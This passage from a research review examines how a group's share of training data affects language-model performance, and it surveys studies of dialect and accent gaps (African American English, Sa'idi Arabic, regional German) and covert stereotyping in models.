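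The experiments with optimisers support Hooker's view. Lezane and colleagues trained models to recognise types of forest from map data in which aspen made up 1.6 per cent of the examples. AdamW's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than gradient descent's on aspen and 2.7 points higher on the majority. Neither optimiser used information about which examples were aspen.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that cleaner data are unlikely to be enough. It cites evidence that models exaggerate human biases and that they prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which it considers unlikely to come from the training data. The second example is less convincing now that models have written or edited about a quarter of web pages. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*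 (2026) more directly compares a medical language model with its own corpus. The model's associations contradicted the corpus in 65.6 per cent of cases, and in 80 per cent of those involving Black patients. These findings concern stereotyping, though, and performance gaps may have different causes.

There is also good evidence that the data themselves matter. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that face-analysis models worked better on darker faces once companies gave them better data. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes a phone app that collected data on potholes. Fewer people in poorer neighbourhoods had smartphones, so the app undercounted the potholes there, and no optimiser could recover the ones that nobody had reported. But the essay also calls collecting representative data in practice an unsolved problem. *On the relationship between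 research parasites and fairness in machine learning* treats that difficulty as a reason to work on model design as well.

In the one-parameter example, the gap disappears if the data are split evenly between the groups, if the loss weights the groups equally, or if the model can tell the groups apart. The gap therefore depends on the data and the design together, as Hooker also concludes, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage comes from each.

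Changing a model's design can alter how it trades one group's errors against another's, but it cannot increase a group's examples from 500 to 9,500. Some design changes, such as giving AAE more weight in the loss, also require developers to label which text is AAE, and much of the text that the tweet-based classifier identifies as AAE is not. Changing the optimiser, the penalty or the length of training requires no such labels, though developers would still need some reliable examples of AAE to check whether the change had helped.

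*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, points out that no one can yet predict a model's bias from the make-up of its training data, so developers have to try to reduce bias by trial and error. To find out how much service for AAE speakers would improve if their share of a corpus doubled, researchers have to double it and measure the result.

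## Experiments that change a group's share of the data

Researchers can test whether a group's share of the data affects how well a model serves it by training the same model several times and changing only the data. They can keep the dataset the same size, so that each example added for one group replaces an example from another. They can also add data from other groups, which lowers a group's share without changing its own examples. The second design helps separate two possible causes of poor performance, since a group with a small share usually also has few examples.

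### Early work on amplification

The first measurements covered associations between gender and activity in photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to label the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but the program labelled the cook as a man in only 16 per cent of new ones. Across 212 activities, the more common gender's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the program's labels than in the training pictures. For activities in which that share was above 70 per cent in training, the increase was 7.2 points.

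Zhao and colleagues then cut the average amplification by 40.5 per cent without retraining the program. They required the gender ratio for each activity, across all the new pictures, to stay close to the ratio in the training data. Accuracy hardly changed, so part of the extra skew came from how the program chose its labels. A program that always picks the most likely word can similarly leave out less common words such as "ain't".

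In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted some of the images in a dataset to create two artificial groups, and varied how often inverted images had the label that the model had to predict. Models exaggerated the link between group and label when it was partial, but not when it was absent or complete. In another test, the researchers blended two images, one indicating the group and the other the label, and varied which was more visible. Models exaggerated the link mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label, and understated it when the label was easier.

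This may help explain why toxicity classifiers flag so many harmless tweets in African American English (AAE). A few spellings are enough to identify the dialect, while judging whether a message is offensive requires understanding it. But Hall and colleagues used only images, two labels and artificial groups, so applying their result to tweets is speculative.

### A formula for a group's error

Performance gaps concern errors, not associations. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data. For a group *g*:

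error ≈ σ² × *n_g*^(−*p*) + τ² × *n*^(−*q*) + δ

Here *n_g* is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the number from all groups. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ, and *p* sets how fast it shrinks as *n_g* grows. The second term shrinks with examples from any group, with τ setting its size and *q* how fast it shrinks. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the model has. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. If σ is zero for a group, its share of the data doesn't affect its error.

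The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. A minority makes up 5 per cent of users, the dataset has 10,000 examples, and for both groups σ² and τ² are 4, *p* and *q* are 0.5, and δ is 0.05. If the minority supplies 500 of the examples, its error is:

4/√500 + 4/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.179 + 0.040 + 0.050 = 0.269

The table shows what happens when the minority's share rises and the dataset stays the same size.

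| Minority's share of the data (%) | Minority's error (%) | Majority's error (%) | Average error over all users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| 12.3 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Doubling the minority's share lowers its error by more than 5 points and raises the majority's by about 0.1. Each additional example is worth less than the one before, so 500 examples matter far more to a group that has 500 than to one that has 9,500. The average over all users is lowest when the minority supplies 12.3 per cent of the data, more than twice its share of the users. Rolf and colleagues derive this best share as:

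best share = (γσ²)^(1/(*p* + 1)) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all groups

where γ is the group's share of the users. They prove that when groups differ only in size, any group of average size or smaller should supply at least its share of the users. Training on an average favours the majority once the data are fixed, but by this formula a developer who can choose the data should over-represent minorities even if the average is all that matters.

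The formula also separates the effect of a group's share from the effect of the amount of data. If the illustrative dataset doubles to 20,000 examples and the minority's share stays at 5 per cent, the minority's error falls to 20.5 per cent. This is slightly lower than if its share of the original dataset had doubled.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets and found that the importance of a group's own examples varied greatly. For pictures of animals and vehicles, τ was close to zero and *p* was about 0.5, so the error depended almost entirely on a group's own examples. Doubling them would cut that part of the error by about 30 per cent. For predicting star ratings from book reviews, *p* was only 0.07 for history books and 0.02 for fantasy. Doubling the reviews of one genre would cut that part of its error by 5 per cent at most, and the total number of reviews mattered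 much more.

The fitted values are imprecise because very different values can fit the same results. In one test, the researchers used pilot samples of 5,000 reviews each to work out the best mix for a new dataset of 40,000. Across ten samples, the recommended share ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. The formula is more useful for understanding why returns diminish than for deciding exactly how much data to collect from each group.

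### When a larger share makes no difference

For some groups, a larger share of the data brings no improvement. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on a random sample of a dataset and then trained them further on 11 mixes. One group's share of the mix ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, while the total number of examples stayed fixed. The four datasets contained handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless.

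For each way of dividing a dataset into groups, the researchers fitted a straight line to a group's accuracy as its share of the data grew. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy is about 14 percentage points higher when the group supplies all the examples than when it supplies none. On the three real-world datasets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the further training included their images. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source when the further training left them out.

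Rarity did not explain why some groups gained more than others, since some groups that were scarce in the first round of training gained nothing from a larger share in the second. Poor initial accuracy and an uneven balance of labels did not explain it across the datasets as a whole either. In the online comments, however, the groups on which the starting model performed worst gained the most from additional examples, with a correlation of 0.93 across 12 groups. This is the only language dataset in the study, so the usual assumption that badly served groups need more data may hold better for text than the overall result implies.

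Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the groups separately. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer computes the answer from it. What that layer learns from one group also applies to another if their representations overlap, but the layer needs examples from both groups if the representations are far apart.

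They illustrated this with a network that classified digits as odd or even. Some digits were red and others green, and the mix of colours in the further training hardly affected accuracy on either colour. But accuracy on digits below 5 dropped sharply when most of the training digits were above 5, and vice versa, because learning that 7 is odd does not help a network classify 3.

To measure separation, the researchers use the total variation distance. This is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in the same region. It is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They calculate it separately for each label, comparing toxic comments with toxic comments, for example. Suppose the distance is at most ε for both labels, and two models differ only in the mix of groups used to train the last layer. They prove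 that:

difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

With ε at 0.02 and a 1-point difference in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can differ by at most 5 points.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the effect, so a small distance guarantees a small effect but a large distance may not produce a large one. For digits above and below 5, the average distance was 0.17, which would allow a group's accuracy to change by at least 34 points. The theorem also assumes a choice between two answers and a representation that stays fixed while the last layer learns. The second assumption made a large difference for the online comments, as the table of accuracy slopes shows.

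| How the comments were divided | Slope, whole model trained | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Mention of race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Mention of religion | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Mention of gender | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Before or after 2017 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.008 | −0.001 |

The mix of training data hardly mattered when only the last layer could change, but when the whole model could change, it needed examples of comments that mentioned sexual orientation to do well on them. A language model forms its representations mostly in pretraining, so the near-zero slopes in the last column are weak evidence about the effects of a skewed pretraining corpus. They are more relevant to a developer who makes small adjustments to a finished model.

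Separation also predicted sensitivity when Alloula and colleagues trained whole models, including from scratch, though the correlations varied from 0.33 to 0.93. To test whether separation causes sensitivity, they penalised separation during the first round of training. Separation fell by about 13 per cent and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, a tiny change in the expected direction.

None of these experiments varied dialect, because they grouped comments by what the comments mention, not by who wrote them. If the explanation applies to dialects, more AAE in a corpus should help most with constructions, such as the habitual "be", that the model cannot interpret from what it learned in Standard American English (SAE).

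### Adding other languages

Experiments can lower a language's share of the training data without removing any of its text, by adding text in other languages. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They gave each model a fixed amount of text in one target language, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and added up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. They expressed each model's performance as the amount of target-language text a single-language model would need to match it.

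When 1 billion tokens of text in similar languages are added to 1 million tokens in one language, that language's share of the training data falls to 0.1 per cent. Yet models trained on the combined text predicted such languages better than models trained on the 1 million tokens alone, an improvement equivalent to having 22 per cent more text in the language. For languages with 1 billion tokens, the same addition reduced their share only to half, but it worsened predictions as much as removing 63 per cent of their text would have.

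A small share of the data was therefore not harmful in itself. Languages with little text benefited from what they shared with the other languages, particularly when the grammar was similar. Languages with plenty of text had less to gain, and Chang and colleagues attribute the losses to all the languages sharing a model with limited capacity. Their largest models had only 45 million parameters.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended this work to models of up to 8 billion parameters, in 774 training runs. To measure how much one language helps another, they trained models on two languages in equal parts and compared them with models trained on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens:

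transfer score = (2*d* − *D*) ÷ *d*

Here *d* is the 42 billion tokens, and *D* is the number of tokens, across both languages, that the two-language model needed to predict the target language equally well. If it needed 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the score is 0 and the second language made no difference. If it needed 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the second language slowed the model's learning of the target language.

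The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated scores for the rest of the 1,444. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not, so some interference was normal. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. One language sometimes helped another without being helped in return, especially when the two had different scripts and origins.

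Longpre and colleagues then replaced the amount of text in their formula for predicting loss with an effective amount:

effective text = own text + Σ (*wᵢ* × text in language *i*) + *w* × all remaining text

Each weight is the value of a token in another language to the target language. The formula resembles the one from Rolf and colleagues, but it can give different weights to different groups outside the target. On language mixtures not used for fitting, a version that counted only the target language's own text explained 64 per cent of the variation in loss. The full version, with separate weights for the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target, explained 82 per cent.

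They also estimated that, with the text divided evenly, a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs 2.74 times as much text in total and a model 1.4 times as large to keep the loss for each language from rising. Each language then has a quarter of its former share and 32 per cent less text, but the model predicts it as well as before. Real corpora are far from evenly divided, and the study did not include dialects. However, text in one language tended to improve the model's predictions in another most when the two shared both a script and a family, and AAE and SAE are more closely related than most such pairs.

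A developer can also start with a multilingual model and train it further on one language. Longpre and colleagues found that, for the eight languages they tested, this worked better than training a new model on that language alone until training reached between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens. Low-resource languages have far less text than that, so starting from a multilingual model is likely to work better for them than training only on their own text.

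### Minutes of speech

Speech recognisers also benefit from training on other languages, so researchers can measure how much a few recordings of a new language add. Liang (2026), in *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, adapted two multilingual recognisers to five endangered languages: Cicipu from Nigeria, Mocho' from Mexico, Toratán from Indonesia, Ulwa from Papua New Guinea and Upper Napo Kichwa from Ecuador. For each language, Liang prepared sets of 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes of transcribed speech, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested the recognisers on a separate 10 minutes.

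Errors fell as the recordings increased, but the improvement began to level off after about an hour of recordings. With less than that, the recogniser MMS did better than XLS-R, which caught up at about an hour. MMS had learned from 1,406 languages and XLS-R from 128. Liang retrained all of XLS-R but adjusted only a small component added to MMS. The two also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show whether size, earlier training or method of adaptation gave MMS its early lead.

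The levelling off matters in practice because an hour of speech in a newly documented language can take 50 hours to transcribe. But an hour may not be enough, since both recognisers still made mistakes with tone, nasal sounds and long consonants, some of which distinguish words in these languages. Liang also did not keep the test speakers out of the training data, because field linguists usually work with the same few people. The recognisers would probably make more errors with a new speaker.

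### Oversampling, reweighting and new data

If a group gets poor service because its share of the training data is small, raising that share should improve the service. The easiest way is to use the group's existing examples more heavily, either by showing them to the model more often (oversampling) or by multiplying their loss by a larger number (reweighting). Rolf and colleagues tested both methods. The methods helped most when a group was almost absent from the training data, and less as the mix improved. Even where they helped most, they did not match the accuracy of a dataset that had a good mix to begin with. Reweighting had little effect on two of the datasets and increased the error on book reviews.

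A related method concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Rolf and colleagues compared it with oversampling on two image datasets, and it reduced group errors more on both. This is some evidence for Hooker's argument that design matters as well as data, though the benefit was again greatest when the data were most skewed.

Oversampling has diminishing returns, which Longpre and colleagues include in their formula. If a language has *U* distinct tokens and the model reads *D* tokens of it in total, with *D* larger than *U*, then:

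effective tokens = *U* × [1 + (1 − *e*^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) ÷ λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With λ at 1, a value chosen only for illustration, reading the same text four times is worth 1.95 times as much as reading it once, and no amount of repetition is worth more than twice as much. In their experiments, the returns for Hindi and Swahili diminished in this way as the models went through the same text many times.

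New data from speakers avoid this limit, but small dialects have few speakers to ask. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) studied AAE and three dialects of England: Yorkshire, Cornish, and Geordie, the dialect of the Newcastle area. They included West Frisian, a close relative of English, for comparison. They adapted 1,000 prompts to each variety and asked four language models to answer in it. Three native speakers judged whether each answer was in the right variety, correct, grammatical, and complete.

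The speakers accepted about 97 per cent of the answers in Yorkshire English and 92 per cent in AAE, but only 61 per cent in Geordie and 40 per cent in Cornish English. Yorkshire English and AAE are also the two dialects that Li and de Wynter estimate to have the most speakers, a number they use as a rough substitute for the amount of text online. The high score for AAE does not contradict the gap in reasoning that Lin and colleagues found, because here the instructions to the models specified which dialect to write and what the judges would look for.

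Li and de Wynter then used the speakers' verdicts to train Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, to predict whether the speakers would accept an answer. This doesn't in itself improve a chatbot, but developers often use models that judge answers to select training data. The table shows how often the model matched the speakers' majority verdict and how much the speakers agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

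| Variety | Agreement between speakers | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.98 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 84.2 | 96.0 |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Cornish | 0.51 | 55.2 | 70.0 |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 71.9 | 76.8 |

The gains for AAE and Yorkshire English are weak evidence that new data can help, because the speakers accepted so many of the answers that a judge approving everything would have done about as well as the trained one. Only the judgements of programming answers improved significantly in these two dialects, and those judgements may depend more on the code than on the dialect. The Cornish result is stronger evidence, since a judge rejecting every answer would have been right only about 60 per cent of the time.

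Li and de Wynter argue that models struggle with small dialects partly because speakers of these dialects disagree about what counts as good usage, so the models have no clear standard to learn. This fits the low scores for Geordie and Cornish, but it does not explain why training helped most in Cornish, where speakers agreed least, and did not help at all in Geordie.

Adding examples that the best-performing model for each variety had written and labelled improved the judge for Yorkshire English and West Frisian but lowered its accuracy by 9.4 points for Cornish English. Training on preferences between pairs of answers, tried only for Cornish English, lowered accuracy by 17.3 points. Neither method did better than the speakers' own labels in any variety. The models were poor sources of Cornish English. They often used Scottish or northern English words and sometimes answered in Cornish,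 the Celtic language. Generated text could therefore increase the dialect's apparent share of a corpus while teaching a model a different dialect or language.

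## The same question in different dialects and accents

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model on different text, but they can test how it responds to different dialects. In a paired test, researchers phrase each question in two dialects, keeping the meaning the same, and compare the model's answers. Ordinary conversations are harder to compare because speakers of African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) may ask about different things.

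A model can get both versions of a question right, both wrong, or only one right. Let *b* be the number of questions it gets right only in the standard variety, and *c* the number it gets right only in the dialect. With *n* questions:

gap in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

McNemar's test, the usual check for chance, uses the same two counts:

test value = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

McNemar's test compares the number of questions a model answers correctly only in the standard variety with the number it answers correctly only in the dialect. The test divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum. If the variety made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20. Counts of 60 and 40 give 4.0, while counts of 510 and 490 give only 0.4, although the model answers 20 fewer questions correctly in the dialect in both cases. When a model changes its answers at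 every small change of wording, researchers therefore need a larger gap before they can attribute it to the dialect.

The design works only if the two versions mean the same thing and the rewritten one is in a dialect that people really use. Researchers who compare accents can use the same script, but they often need different speakers, so the voice changes along with the accent.

### Reasoning questions in African American English

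Lin and colleagues took their 1,216 questions from seven existing tests. An AAE speaker rewrote each question in AAE, another edited it to sound natural, and someone who did not speak AAE checked that the numbers and conditions had not changed. The researchers then gave both versions to 13 models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows seven of the models. Lin and colleagues calculated the gaps, which are in percentage points, before rounding the scores.

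| Model | SAE (%) | AAE (%) | Gap | Gap with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 |

All 13 models scored lower on African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Llama-3-8B. The average score fell from 59.7 to 52.9 per cent.

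About four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap came from planning questions, which made up a fifth of the test and ask how long a plan will take when some of its steps can run at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3 per cent of these in SAE but 31.2 per cent in AAE, and lost 5 points or less on each of the other kinds of question. When told to reason step by step, it solved 66.2 per cent of the same AAE planning questions, so it could evidently understand most of them and had failed partly because of how it went about answering.

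The instruction does not narrow the gap for every model, since it widened GPT-4's. Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores in both dialects, but scores on AAE stayed below what the models had achieved on SAE without such help. The models also produced more text, so AAE speakers who pay by the token could be charged more and still get worse answers.

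Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the gap. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE ones. The larger models still did worse on AAE than on misspelled SAE. In another test, the researchers used grammatical rules to insert AAE features into the SAE questions. Scores fell as they inserted more features, but never as far as on the questions that people had rewritten in AAE.

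Rules for converting Standard American English (SAE) into African American English (AAE) miss much of how AAE speakers phrase things. In one programming question, "encode the answer" in the SAE version became "wrap it up" in the AAE version. Such phrases predicted GPT-4o's failures better than textbook features of AAE such as "finna" did. A test built from rules would therefore probably understate the gap in performance between the two dialects.

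But "wrap it up" may also be vaguer than "encode the answer", even to someone who grew up speaking AAE. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and did not give the function that name. A human reader might have hesitated too. Giving both versions to AAE speakers and comparing their scores on each would show how much of the gap comes from vagueness.

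Yang's tests showed that the gap persists in models newer than those of 2024, and it also affects varieties other than AAE. When Pan and colleagues inserted features of several varieties, including Appalachian, Indian and Singaporean English, into general-knowledge questions, performance dropped by 0.5 to 5 per cent.

### A preference for Cairo

Most tests compare a dialect with a standard language, but *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares two dialects of Egyptian Arabic. One is the speech of educated people in Cairo, which has high prestige and which language technologists often treat as the whole of Egyptian Arabic. The other is Sa'idi, which comes from the south and is the country's second most spoken dialect. Many Egyptians stereotype its speakers as rural and uneducated, and earlier work had found little Sa'idi in online text.

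The researchers took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi writing and changed Sa'idi features to their Cairene equivalents, usually one at a time. For example, Cairene speakers mark the future in "I'll tell you" with an "h" at the start of the verb, while Sa'idi speakers use a different consonant. A third version of each sentence replaced the feature with a nonsense form of similar length, such as a "d" to mark the future. This gave 134 sets of three sentences.

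Eida and colleagues then calculated how well five models predicted each version, averaged over its length. Four of the models predicted the Cairene version best about 80 per cent of the time and the nonsense version best about 2 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, predicted the Cairene version best only 50 per cent of the time.

The models did not treat Sa'idi as gibberish. Sa'idi ranked above the nonsense form in around 90 per cent of the cases where Cairene came first. For most models, it fell about midway between Cairene and the nonsense form.

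This result is stronger because the sentences were originally Sa'idi, so the models preferred the Cairene feature even though it was out of place. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, found a similar pattern in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models preferred SAE continuations even after a passage in AAE, so a message in AAE may not be enough to make them write AAE.

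Llama's weaker preference may be due to poorer command of both dialects rather than fairness. It ranked the nonsense version first in 11 per cent of cases, over five times as often as the other models.

Eida and colleagues also compared whole sentences in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, with translations from Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan, and the results fit the pattern less neatly. Most models ranked the standard version first, as expected, but they ranked Aswan, in the Sa'idi-speaking south, above Cairo. This comparison is less controlled than the 134 sets because whole translations differ in many ways at once. It still suggests that the preference found in those sets concerns particular features and may not extend to everything a southern speaker writes.

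Eida and colleagues attribute the preference for Cairene to the scarcity of Sa'idi text, but they did not examine or change the models' training data. One of the five models, NileChat, had received further pretraining on Egyptian Arabic. It was the only one that preferred Egyptian Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic, but it still favoured Cairene over Sa'idi about as strongly as the other Arabic-focused models did. The researchers did not test the version of NileChat from before this pretraining, so they could not measure its effect. The most likely explanation for the preference for Cairene is that the Egyptian text was mostly Cairene. If so, raising a language's share of the training data may help only speakers of the dialect that already dominates that language's text.

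### Exam questions in Cairene and Sa'idi

To test whether a model's preference for one wording affects how accurately it answers, Eida and colleagues used three sets of multiple-choice exam questions. ArabicMMLU is in Modern Standard Arabic, while AraDiCE and DialectalArabicMMLU are in Egyptian Arabic. The researchers searched the questions for 24 grammatical features and replaced each one with its Cairene, Sa'idi or nonsense form.

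Sa'idi forms that changed a single feature lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points compared with Cairene forms, and in one case raised it by 0.1. More than half of these edits only shortened the word for "in" or "on" to a single letter, which is a weak test of a dialect. The table gives accuracy on questions with at least two changes.

| Exam | Model | Cairene forms (%) | Sa'idi forms (%) | Nonsense forms (%) |
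|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | Jais 2 | 64.5 | 61.2 | 55.9 |
| ArabicMMLU | Llama | 38.7 | 36.7 | 34.8 |
| ArabicMMLU | NileChat | 43.2 | 41.3 | 37.6 |
| AraDiCE | Jais 2 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| AraDiCE | Llama | 37.2 | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| AraDiCE | NileChat | 43.6 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | Jais 2 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | Llama | 36.4 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | NileChat | 44.3 | 41.6 | 37.5 |

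Every model scored 0.8 to 3.9 points lower with Sa'idi forms on every exam. For Jais 2, an Arabic and English model, the drop with Sa'idi forms was 30 to 46 per cent as large as the drop with nonsense. Llama is poorly suited to comparing dialects because its scores are not far above the 25 to 29 per cent that guessing would earn, and on AraDiCE even nonsense made almost no difference to them.

Eida and colleagues also looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly in Cairene. NileChat got up to 36 per cent of those questions wrong in Sa'idi, but the loss was nearly as large in the other direction. Of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got about 30 per cent wrong in Cairene.

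The single-feature version of AraDiCE, with 13,400 edited questions, shows how this happens. By the published percentages, NileChat answered about 1,870 questions correctly in Cairene but not in Sa'idi, and about 1,805 in Sa'idi but not in Cairene. It therefore got about 65 fewer right in Sa'idi, a drop of half a percentage point. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 1.1, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. NileChat was probably guessing on many questions, and a lucky guess on one version often fails on the other.

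Jais 2 changed its answers between dialects far less often, but the changes more consistently put Sa'idi at a disadvantage. It got about 569 questions right only in Cairene and 382 right only in Sa'idi, for a test value of about 37. Eida and colleagues found a significant disadvantage for Sa'idi in most of their tests of Jais 2, but in only some of those of Llama and NileChat, even though NileChat strongly preferred Cairene sentences. A strong preference for one dialect therefore doesn't reliably predict a large loss of accuracy in the other.

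Inserting two Sa'idi features into a Cairene question produces a mixture that nobody quite writes, and some of the loss could come from that. The ArabicMMLU results partly answer this objection, because Cairene and Sa'idi features are both out of place in Modern Standard Arabic, and the models still did worse with the Sa'idi ones. The feature list came from surveys of the dialect published decades ago, though the researchers adjusted it to match recent recordings. A question written entirely in Sa'idi, including its vocabulary, might cause a larger drop. All three models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably score higher in both dialects.

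### Open-ended answers and spoken questions

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so researchers have to judge the quality of the reply. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave lower-quality replies to prompts in minoritised dialects of English, and typing errors made the problem worse. Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of ten varieties of English evaluate replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replies to the less prestigious varieties often contained demeaning or stereotypical language. The models sometimes imitated the user's dialect so badly that speakers took it for mockery.

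Spoken questions let researchers change the accent without changing the words. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models that accept speech on spoken exam questions. One model's accuracy in English ranged only from 78.75 to 80.5 per cent across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by up to 5.25 points, three times the largest difference between voices. Overall, the nine models were much more sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the options than to the speaker's gender.

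Differences between accents may be larger when people ask for advice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares speech models' replies to the same content spoken in six accents, with a language model as the judge. One model, LFM2-Audio, scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness when the speaker had a southern British accent than when the speaker had an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies overall, the largest difference was 0.14 points. The judge found the replies equally respectful in 88 per cent of comparisons, so a user who received worse advice would have little reason to suspect it from the tone.

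These differences depended on the scoring method. When the judge instead picked the best and worst reply from each group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

*VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people and found the most accent bias in requests for advice and the least in reviews of candidates. With a second set of recordings, the average bias scores were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews. That set had only 24 speakers, so one unusual voice could have influenced the result for an accent. But the second set also had different sentences and first languages, and the models still ranked in a similar order of bias (correlation 0.76), which one unusual voice is unlikely to explain. A speech model can also give a poor answer because it transcribed the speaker's words incorrectly.

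### Judgements of the speaker

Other paired tests check for stereotyping by asking a model to judge the person who wrote a text. Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise technique to study such judgements in people since the 1960s. Listeners rate recordings of the same phrase in different accents.

Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues adapted this technique to language models in a 2024 study. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, they gave models short texts in AAE and SAE and asked them to describe someone who says this. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that the models included GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's T5. All the models described AAE speakers in far more negative terms than SAE speakers. They were also more likely to assign AAE speakers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them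 to death.

The prompts never mentioned race. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the descriptions were more positive. Neither post-training on human preferences nor making the model larger removed the hidden prejudice. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that companies were "playing whack-a-mole", improving only where critics had already complained.

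Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found similar prejudice in German (AIhub, *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects*, 2025). They tested ten models, including GPT-5, on texts in Standard German and seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Low German and two varieties of Frisian, which linguists usually class as a separate language. The models tended to describe people who wrote in Standard German as educated and organised, and dialect writers as rural or uneducated. When asked to choose between two fictional people, the models tended to assign the dialect writer to farm work or an anger-management workshop.

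Some of these judgements differ from human stereotypes. People have traditionally thought of German dialect speakers as friendly, but the models more often gave that label to writers of Standard German. The models may have learned from their training text to associate standard language with good qualities in general, as well as learning particular stereotypes.

Naming the dialect also strengthened the bias against German dialect speakers, whereas naming African Americans made the models in Hofmann's study more positive. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits Kalluri's explanation, because companies have had far more complaints about racism than about prejudice against Bavarians.

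The measured bias also depends on how a test presents the two texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matching tweets in AAE and SAE, either one at a time or together, and found a larger bias when the models saw both tweets. Tests that make a model choose between two people, as part of the German study did, may therefore exaggerate the bias it would show when judging one dialect writer alone. They may be a fair guide to software that ranks job applicants against each other.

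### Race, prestige and unfamiliar spelling

Comparing AAE with SAE doesn't show why models treat them differently. Models might associate AAE with Black people, with low social status, or just with unusual text. To separate race from status, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties: SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. If models penalise writers for seeming Black, they should penalise both Nigerian varieties. If they penalise low prestige, Nigerian Standard English should do much better than Pidgin.

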